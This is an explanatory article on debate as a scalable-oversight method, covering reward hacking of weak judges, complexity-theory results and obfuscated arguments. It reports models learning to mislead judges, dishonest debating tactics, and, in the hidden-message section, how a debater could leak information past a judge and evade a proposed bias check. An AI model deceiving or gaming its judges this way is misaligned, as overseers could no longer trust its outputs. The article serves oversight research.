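# Debate between language models: oversight by a weaker judge, reasoning, and text classification

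## The oversight problem and the debate proposal

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two instances of a model argue before a judge, who decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot reliably check alone. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, where a reader who does not understand the science cannot give feedback that improves it.

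### Why ratings stop working

Developers train most language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The methods differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of outputs, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. This reward model then scores the first model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model acting as judge scores the answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs submitted code against tests. Research designs and policy advice can't be verified this way, so training on them depends on the opinion of a person or a model.

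*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the weakness of this arrangement in terms of three rewards. The developer would like to reward correctness but has to rely on the approval of people with limited time, and the training algorithm usually receives a reward model's imitation of that approval. The three rise together as long as the raters can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they cannot, a wrong answer with a convincing justification gets as much reward as a right one, and training strengthens whatever wins approval most easily. RLHF then produces models that merely sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. This is a case of reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward by exploiting errors in the scoring without doing the task any better, and it can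 happen without anyone intending to deceive.

A sum from a school mathematics problem shows how small the exploited error can be. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models with a language model's verdict as the only reward. One problem asked how many pictures three children had drawn. The model in training worked out correctly that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, explained each step fluently, and gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times its size, accepted the answer. With another judge, acceptance of the same small model's answers rose from 69% to 90% over training while its accuracy slipped from 61% to 59%. Rewarding it for correct answers instead raised its accuracy by about five points, so the lack of progress came from the judge. (A still smaller model made no clear gain under either reward.)

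A more capable judge would help, but none is available for the most advanced systems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to use the previous generation of models to judge the next. But Krumdick and colleagues, cited in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), found that without a reference answer, model judges struggle to assess correctness on questions they could not answer themselves.

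The often-cited evidence from human raters is weaker than it appears. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check each of a model's answers to questions about long stories. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more answers although correctness hardly changed, and in one setting the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model had never received the stories. The model in training had received versions cut so short that they no longer contained the answers to 86 to 88% of the questions. In the one setting they re-ran, with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising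 for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. How strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF remains uncertain. The faulty setup is still consistent with the mechanism, because a model that could not find the right answer, scored by another that could not recognise it, could learn little except how to argue for its answers.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues propose to leave the judge as it is and to add a second expert with an interest in exposing the first one's mistakes. The simplest version runs as follows:

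1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as possible.

For step 4, the paper suggests instructing the judge that "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One model can play both sides, which keeps the agents evenly matched. The debates are for training the model. After training, the model can answer the question directly, without steps 3 to 5.

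Recent experiments assign numerical rewards in step 5. Kenton and colleagues use a format in which a proposer offers a solution and a critic argues against it. A weaker model judges each exchange eight times. The proposer's reward, *r*, is its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If the proposer wins six votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

The 2018 paper illustrates why a short exchange might be enough with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single chain of objections and never reads a full comparison of the two places. An agent who abandons the chain, for example by proposing Hawaii, concedes the point. Each agent would have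 used a stronger objection if it had found one, so the chain is also evidence that the arguments nobody made were weaker. With ideal players, a judge with little time can use debate to settle questions far harder than it could answer alone, a result that Irving and colleagues take from complexity theory.

Unlike in a courtroom or a debating competition, neither agent in the game has to defend an assigned side, and both may argue for the same answer. An agent may also claim that the question is too hard to settle, and the judge should reward that claim if the agent can defend it against the other's objections.

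### The central assumption

The proposal depends on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds for a given judge and kind of question, an agent that lies will lose to one that exposes the lie, so honesty becomes the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues also hope that at every Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They present the claim about lying as an empirical matter and devote much of the paper to ways it could be false.

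Several of these problems concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so a false opening statement that matches the judge's prior view may survive any refutation. The judge may also be unable to follow the argument. A dispute over a proof of several thousand pages can come down to one inference between terms the judge has never seen, and the judge could miss a flaw there. Debate suits some other questions badly because it examines one line of argument, while the right conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence taken together. The claim can also fail if the liar is the stronger debater, or if the honest agent knows that something is wrong but cannot find the error.

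An experimenter can detect some of these failures by asking for the judge's opinion after each turn. If that opinion still swings with every new statement at the end of the debate, the verdict depends on who spoke last. This check does not detect cases where a lie has succeeded and the judge is confident in the wrong verdict.

Training could also go wrong even if the assumption holds. Both agents might learn to be honest and, with no lies to catch, lose the habit of catching them, which would let one of them start lying again. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that rules out such cycles, but they were encouraged by the success of self-play in games such as Go.

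### The first experiment: pixels of a digit

Language models in 2018 could not sustain a debate in prose, so the paper's experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two agents saw an image that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. One agent claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing single pixels from the pen strokes, four or six in total. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The judge then decided which claimed digit better fitted the revealed pixels.

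Irving and colleagues trained the judge in advance on randomly chosen stroke pixels and kept it fixed during the game. The agents were search programs rather than trained networks, and they explored 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. For each image, the honest agent faced all nine possible lies, and the liar needed only one to succeed.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, false digit fixed in advance | Debate, liar free to adapt |
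|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Later work usually quotes the figures of 85.2% and 88.9%. They are not fully comparable with the results for the judge alone, because the judge alone had to choose among ten digits and the judge of a debate between two. The last column removes this difference because the liar does not commit to a digit and wins whenever the judge names any wrong one. Debate still beat random pixels in that column, but by much smaller margins of 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. Turn order also mattered. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest agent won 51.0% of games when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second.

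The lies that succeeded against a fixed claim were mostly of a few kinds, such as calling a 5 an 8 or a 4 a 9, probably because the rules let agents reveal only inked pixels. Otherwise, an honest agent could have disproved an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 has ink. How hard a lie was to defend therefore depended partly on what the rules let the other side show.

The experiment is weak evidence for the larger proposal. It tested image classification without language, and the agents' advantage was that they could see the picture. The paper openly states that "knows more" stands in for "thinks better". The setup also guaranteed that revealed pixels were accurate, a guarantee that sentences in an argument lack. A companion game, in which people argued in words over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, was only played informally.

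### Two kinds of gap, and what to compare debate with

An invented case helps to distinguish the conditions used in later experiments. A tenant asks whether she may leave her flat in March without paying a penalty. Clause 12 of her forty-page lease allows this, but clause 31 withdraws the right from tenants who have paid their rent late. She has paid late, so the correct answer is no.

If the debaters have the lease and the judge does not, there is an information gap, which an accurate quotation of clause 31 could close. There is a capability gap if the judge has the whole lease but is a weaker reader and fails to connect the two clauses. A quotation then supplies nothing new, and an argument helps only if it gets the judge to follow the reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly distinguishes recovering hidden material from checking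 a visible answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who supervise systems more capable than themselves will face capability gaps, in reasoning as well as in knowledge. Success with hidden evidence is therefore only indirect support for the use proposed in the 2018 paper.

With either gap, an experimenter needs to know how well the judge would have done without a debate. In direct question answering, the judge alone decides whether the tenant may leave, with or without access to the lease. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues, who introduced this condition, randomly assign the consultant to argue for yes or no and let the judge ask questions. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which an expert that the judge cannot check is dishonest half of the time.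 In open consultancy, which Roger (2024) proposed in a post of that name, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In a debate, one model tells the judge that the tenant may leave and another that she may not. In the proposer and critic format of debate, one model answers and the other assesses that answer.

The choice of baseline has a large effect on how good debate looks. Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat, because in half of the cases the judge reads only the argument for the wrong answer. Roger considers open consultancy, where the consultant picks which answer to defend, the more informative test. A consultant that wants only to convince, and knows how convincing a case it can make for each answer, will pick the correct answer whenever the case for it is more convincing. If true answers are easier to argue for, an opponent is then unnecessary. A reply to the post disputed this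 premise. It argued that a judge without expertise might find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational and a proof that it is irrational equally plausible when reading either alone, and that the truth gains its advantage from the comparison. Whether truth is more persuasive on its own or only next to its rival probably varies with the judge and the subject. Open consultancy is also a useful baseline because it closely resembles ordinary RLHF, where a model picks its own answer and tries to make it acceptable.

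### Training, answering and discussing

Researchers use the word "debate" for activities with different aims. In the 2018 proposal, debate is a training procedure in which the judge's verdicts serve as rewards for the model. Debate can also be used at inference time, when a developer stages a debate about the tenant's question between finished models and takes the verdict as the answer, without further training. Many experiments take this second form because it takes fewer resources. Kenton and colleagues describe their 2024 tests of this kind as a proxy, since under the theory, supervision is expected to be accurate only after training on the judge's signal is complete. In everyday use there is usually no debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy.

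A third practice, which many papers call "multi-agent debate", is better described as multi-agent discussion. Several models answer the tenant's question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and usually choose a final answer by majority vote. Elasky and colleagues rightly distinguish this from debate before a judge. The models in a discussion have no opponent to beat and no weaker supervisor to convince, so a gain in accuracy does not test whether lies are hard to defend.

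Even within debate proper, success can mean that the judge reaches more accurate verdicts or that the proposer gives more accurate answers, and one can happen without the other. Suppose that 80% of a proposer's answers are right, and that the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 30% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 42% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. But the proposer still earns three times as much reward on average for a right answer as for a wrong one, so training can still improve it. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues (2026) saw something like this, where the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

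The reverse is common in experiments that assign the sides. The judge may become more accurate, but no model has proposed an answer of its own, so none can be shown to have improved. Michael identified this gap in the research in 2024, noting that experiments had shown more accurate supervisors, although the aim was to train more truthful models. That aim matters in practice because a model trained by debate normally answers without an opponent or a judge, and its users receive the proposer's answer.

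## How a judge with little time can check a long argument

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters can compute for as long as they like. The aim is to work out which yes-or-no questions such a judge can settle with their help.

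### From one prover to two opponents

Three classes of questions matter here:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

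The judge alone can answer the questions in P. With a single message from one expert adviser, called a "prover", it can also answer those in NP. For example, the prover can show that a very large sudoku has a solution by filling in the grid, and the judge only has to check the rows, columns and boxes. If *H* is the judge's procedure and *q* is the question, the answer is yes when there is a message *x* that the judge accepts, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*).

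A single message is little help in deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of turns. The value of an opening move depends on every possible reply, on every answer to that reply, and so on. Two opponents can settle the question by playing the game. Alice, who says yes, plays first, Bob plays second, and the judge checks only the rules and the final score. Alice can win against any opponent exactly when

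∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

This means that Alice has a move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further move, and so on, until the judge decides in Alice's favor. A debate has the same form, with statements in place of moves. By a textbook theorem, every question in PSPACE also has this form, with a number of moves that grows polynomially with the question's length. Two optimal debaters therefore let a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE. The judge reads only one line of argument, as in the debate about Alaska and Bali.

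A judge can also decide any problem in PSPACE with a single prover, if the judge may ask it random questions over many rounds. The proof of this result rewrites the judge's procedure as algebra, which requires the procedure's code. Nobody has the code for human judgment, so theorists model a person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The single-prover result fails when the procedure includes an oracle, but the debate result still holds. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give this as the reason researchers turned to a second debater. They also show that one prover is enough when changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the final answer, because the judge can then rely on spot checks.

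### Finding one wrong step in a million

A debate can reduce how much of a long computation a judge must check. In an invented example, Alice claims to know the balance of an account after 1,048,576 transactions (2 to the power of 20), and Bob says her figure is wrong. The judge has time to look up only one transaction. In each round, Alice states the balance at the middle of the disputed range of transactions, and Bob says which half contains an error. Suppose Alice's figures are correct until she misstates the effect of transaction 700,000.

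| Round | Disputed stretch | Alice states the balance after | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | second half |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | first half |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | second half |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | first half |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 699,998 to 700,000 | 699,999 | second half |

After 20 rounds, one transaction is left. The judge looks it up and checks whether it accounts for the change in Alice's balance.

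Alice cannot hide an error by choosing her figures cleverly. The stretch starts with a correct balance and ends with a wrong one, so if her middle figure is correct, there is an error in the second half, and if it is wrong, there is an error in the first. Bob can therefore always choose a half that contains an error. If Alice has told the truth throughout, the final check succeeds whichever halves Bob chooses.

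Doubling the number of transactions adds only one round, so 100 rounds would cover a computation of 2 to the power of 100 steps. The judge has to read the intermediate results, and PSPACE's limit on memory keeps them short enough for that. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Alice states the count for the whole range and for half of it, and Bob picks the half where the count is wrong. After repeated halving, the judge only has to add a few numbers and test a single one for primality.

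They call these arguments "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. For one thing, an honest Alice has to know the middle figure, and no computer can carry out 2 to the power of 100 steps to find it. The method also fails when the steps involve chance. In a simulated weather forecast, Alice could pick a lucky outcome at every step, each plausible by itself, and arrive at a result that would almost never occur.

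### Debaters with limited time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses both problems. In its model, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than it takes to solve the task, and still beats a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work than either debater, and the number of human judgments it needs does not grow with the length of the computation.

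The judge and both debaters can consult an oracle that represents human judgment. During training, a real person answers the judge's questions, while the model predicts what a person would say when a debater asks. Only the judge's questions require human time, so a developer could train a model to draft long contracts while raters read a few sentences of each. After training, the debate continues without people, and the developer trusts the output of one debater, Alice, as long as the other, Bob, finds no flaw in it.

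Their simplest protocol is the halving method, in which the judge still has to read about 20 intermediate results. A second protocol, based on cross-examination, replaces the 20 rounds with one exchange:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, step by step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier lines it depends on, and checks it, asking a person if the step calls for human judgment.

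In the account example, Alice writes down all the balances, Bob answers "700,000", and the judge reads two balances and one transaction. Alice has committed to every line before Bob chooses, so she cannot adapt her story to his question. The name refers to a more general rule that lets each side question copies of the other that cannot communicate. This makes it harder to keep a lie consistent, because no copy knows what the others have said. To create such a copy of a language model, it is enough to remove the earlier messages from its context.

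People also disagree with one another, so the paper's main protocol treats each human answer as a random draw. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with the instruction to leave out any study that has a clear methodological flaw. Each step then works as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a human rater would say yes, for example 3/4 that a certain study has a clear flaw.
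2. Each debater obtains a random number from a copy of the other. The two numbers together decide whether the step comes out as yes or no, with the probability that Alice stated, and neither side can steer the result.
3. Bob accepts the step or stops the debate.
4. If he stops it, the judge puts the question to human raters many times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to her figure, and Bob wins if it is not.

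If Bob never objects, the output of the last step is the verdict. Alice can no longer choose a run of lucky outcomes, because the shared random numbers determine each outcome.

The number of ratings in step 4 depends on the computation's sensitivity, *K*, but not on its length. If the probability of each human answer shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by at most *K* times as much. With *K* = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed question, because Alice's figure has to match the raters to within one part in 600. With that many ratings, the judge reaches the right verdict with a probability of at least 3/5, which repetition can raise. Better constants would reduce the number of ratings, but estimating a percentage so precisely would still take hundreds of thousands of answers, so the result does not show that the method is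 practical.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits the judge inspects. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function is the smallest number of bits, in the input and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest debater does. The transcript may be any length.

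Their main theorem is that PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of functions with a debate query complexity of O(log *n*), where *n* is the number of bits in the input. The judge therefore reads at most a fixed multiple of log *n* bits, and doubling the length of the input raises that limit by only a fixed number of bits. The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm also receives advice, a string of polynomial length that is the same for all inputs of a given length.

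The proof that every function in this class needs so few bits applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. The judge's procedure in an ordinary debate is equivalent to a circuit of *m* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, so the judge doesn't have to run the circuit, and Bob names a gate she got wrong. The judge reads log₂ *m* bits to get the gate's number and three more to get its two inputs and claimed output, which are enough to check the gate. Since *m* grows polynomially with *n*, the total is O(log *n*).

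For the converse, suppose that a judge inspects only O(log *n*) bits of each debate. Across all possible debates, it can inspect only polynomially many different positions. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge never inspects, and a polynomial-size table, supplied as advice, can list everything the judge might do.

Few judges can manage with fewer inspections. A judge that inspects *k* bits one after another can reach at most about 2^*k* different positions, depending on the values it finds, so a function that depends on all *n* input bits requires at least log₂ *n* inspections. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three inspections.

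The paper's conclusion gives around 20 inspected bits for a million-bit input, which is log₂ *n* without the constants. If the judge's circuit had *n*² gates, the bound would be about 43 bits. That is still very few, but bits are a poor measure of human effort. A gate has two inputs and a known rule, while a person checking one sentence of a legal argument may have to read several pages to understand it.

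### A hidden message in a correct debate

All these theorems concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what else a transcript can convey in the cross-examination protocol with random human answers. The protocol must tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, since nobody can estimate them perfectly. Holland and colleagues prove that Alice can use this tolerance to send a message and still win.

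Suppose Alice knows a yes-or-no fact unrelated to the verdict. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the fact is true and subtracts Δ if it is false. Bob makes his own estimates and objects only when hers are too far off. As long as Δ is below a limit that depends on *K*, the probability that the judge accepts Alice's claim stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the computation would give. Meanwhile, the information that the transcript reveals about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of the total.

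The leak is slow. With *K* = 1, Δ must be less than 1/2400, and Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. A human judge would not notice such small shifts. To read the message, one must know what the unbiased probabilities would have been, which another copy of the model might be able to work out. The paper shows that the protocol leaves this channel open, but it contains no experiments with language models, so whether a model would learn to use the channel is unknown. Debaters have much more freedom in ordinary language. Holland and colleagues mention a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, using evidence selected to also suggest that neglected maintenance is the cause.

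Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also object to a persistent bias over the last *W* rounds. A constant bias accumulates over those rounds, while small errors in both directions tend to cancel out. Under the new rule, an unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, and one whose bias exceeds a threshold wins with probability at most 1/150. The threshold falls as *W* grows, but *W* must exceed 256 before it drops below the limit under which Alice was previously safe. With *K* = 1, checking a window of that length would take about 11 billion human ratings. The rule also tests only the sum of the errors, so Alice could evade it by alternating the direction of her bias in a pattern that the reader knows. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they analysed.

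Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove a related limit for debates about confidential evidence, such as medical records. If both debaters have the evidence, a dishonest one can reveal it. Even if only the honest debater has it, no protocol can guarantee for every question about such evidence that the opponent and the judge can't recover it from the debate.

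### What the theorems assume

| Result | Debaters | Judge | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate reaches PSPACE | Unlimited computing power, optimal play | Polynomial-time algorithm that follows its rules without error | Yes or no, in PSPACE, with exact rules |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed human answers | The honest one can carry out the computation and predict human answers; the dishonest one has no limits | Checks one step correctly; people always give the same answer | Agreed instructions and a written solution that a person could check in full, given enough time |
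| Doubly-efficient debate, random human answers | As above, with very precise predictions and independent copies | Can collect many ratings; their average counts as the truth | As above, and small shifts in human answers barely change the result |
| O(log *n*) inspected bits | Unlimited computing power, optimal play | Inspects bits and applies a fixed rule without error | A fixed function with an exact definition |
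| Hidden message | Alice adds a constant bias to good estimates; Bob follows the honest rule | As for random human answers | As for random human answers, with no nearly certain steps and real initial doubt about the hidden fact |

Language models may fail to meet several of these conditions. They do not play optimally, so Bob may leave out an argument because he overlooked it, not because it fails. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful, and Chiesa and colleagues also call the honesty of one debater a strong assumption. The objection is fair for a single verdict, which is reliable only if a debater actually plays the honest strategy. But the theorems show that an honest strategy wins, rather than assuming that a model is honest, so a model trained to win has a reason to adopt that strategy. Training may still fail to find it. *Towards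 a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models on such problems, and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

The precision required of the debaters is also unrealistic. With *K* = 1, the proof for random human answers requires an honest Alice to predict the share of raters who would say yes to within one part in 1,200. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that their model may overestimate what AI systems can do, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough. Copies of one model may not be independent either, since they share weights and could tell the same lie without communicating. The problem with the random numbers is easier to fix, because a version of the proof checked by the computer program Lean takes them from an outside source.

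The theorems treat whatever people answer, or answer on average, as correct, so they cover random disagreement but not errors that most people share. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops part of this assumption for conversations with a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates have to be determined for each application.

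The condition on the question may be the hardest to meet. Bob can find Alice's mistake in the account because he can add up the transactions himself. An argument about economic policy has no agreed list of steps to repeat, and Bob may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reports that this difficulty cast doubt on the original hope of breaking any complex problem into checkable parts, and that later protocols such as prover-estimator debate avoid it only when the answer is not too sensitive to any one part.

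## Arguments whose errors are too hard to find

Bob wins the debate about the account because he can work out which half of the transactions contains the error. A team at OpenAI began to study debates between people in 2019, and in those debates the honest side could not always work out which part of an argument contained the error.

### Debates between people about physics

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first half-year of this work in *Writeup*. Two people who understood a physics question debated it before a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a clearly worse answer and was free to mislead. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick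 the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They chose such a high target because they were looking for rules that give honesty a clear, systematic advantage.

The early debates, in free text, fell short of this even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, or pretended not to understand them and asked new ones. The team therefore added a rule for each tactic it met. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a post from December 2020, list the main ones:

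| Dishonest tactic | Rule added |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Each side states a few short claims and objects to the other's; the next round covers one disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| Using a phrase in two senses | Cross-examination of a copy of the debater |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters can also dispute which answer the claims support |
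| Returning to the same question without end | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate continues |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Scores depend on the accuracy of stated probabilities, not on wins |

A debate about an iceberg shows why cross-examination was necessary. The dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes from the iceberg, its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill over. An increase would make the water spill over if the term means the ice and the air together, but then there is no increase. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked. Cross-examination questions a copy of the debater that does not know which step is under attack, so the copy has to choose one meaning. Since people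 can't be copied, the rules for human debates let a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

Even after all these changes, a wrong argument still counted as correct under the team's rules if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one jet went farther. Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

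### One false step in a hundred

An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither debater can locate with feasible effort. Suppose a liar supports a false answer with a 100-step argument that works only if every step is true, and one step is false. Both debaters know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong, so the honest debater can only challenge one at random. In 99 debates out of 100, the judge checks a true step and the liar wins. The honest debater would need 69 debates to have an even chance of catching the error at least once, or nearly 700,000 if the argument had a million steps.

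The honest debater could tell the judge, "There is an error here, but I cannot find it." But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 100 steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, another who doubts it, and a checked step that turns out to be true. If the judge ignores such doubts, it will accept obfuscated arguments, but if it gives them weight, it will reject sound arguments whenever a debater claims to doubt them.

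Asking for probabilities does not help much. The honest debater would call each step 99% certain and the liar would call it 100% certain, so the judge would have to tell 99% from 100%. The physics debates came close to this. In one pair of honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

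A liar can build such an argument without knowing where its error will be. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* any statement that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false. The liar makes two claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, because *F* is false. The liar can split each claim again in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds there are 128 claims that look equally suspicious, and exactly one of them is false.

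Suppose a liar argues that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography, is prime. The liar can claim that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, but an opponent who could reliably pick the false half of this argument would be able to factor RSA-2048. Nobody has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

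Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular argument to defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust proofs of this kind. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no way to tell these from honest ones. An expert might sense that an argument's approach to a problem is needlessly messy, but this sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. The people who built the arguments also judged how well the errors were hidden, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find them. The work shows that obfuscation is possible in ordinary language, but not how often trained models would use it.

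If honest debaters cannot find errors, debate can support only arguments that are short enough to check at random, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. The class of problems it can decide then shrinks from PSPACE to MA, in which a prover writes out a full proof and the judge checks it using random numbers. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments. Doubly-efficient debate accepts this limit by making Alice write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a version people can judge may be too long for even an AI system to produce.

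### Estimating errors instead of finding them

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask Bob only to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, instead of finding the error. Alice has to show that his estimates are off. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a first version in 2025, but its main theorem contained a mistake, which three new co-authors found and repaired.

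The debate has *d* levels of splitting. The number *ρ* (rho) limits how sensitive an argument may be to errors in its parts.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims, and a fixed rule determines the truth of the claim from theirs.
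3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims and to combinations of them, such as "exactly one of these is false".
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false. The rule turns these marks into a value for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false, and the program compares this value with Bob's earlier probability.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that subclaim.
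6. At the bottom level, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

With *k* levels left to go, Alice's reward for the comparison is

*ρ*^(−*k*) · *s* · (*v* − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability, *v* is the value from the draw or from the person, and *s* is +1 if Alice called *p* too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she accepted it. Bob receives the negative of her reward. Each level counts *ρ* times as much as the one above it.

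Suppose Bob calls a claim 90% likely and then gives its subclaims probabilities that make it only 60% likely. If Alice said "too high", she gains 0.3 on average before the weighting. This keeps Bob from lying about a true claim, because he must either keep lying until the person contradicts him or return to the truth earlier and contradict himself. In both cases, an honest Alice gains enough to outweigh her earlier losses.

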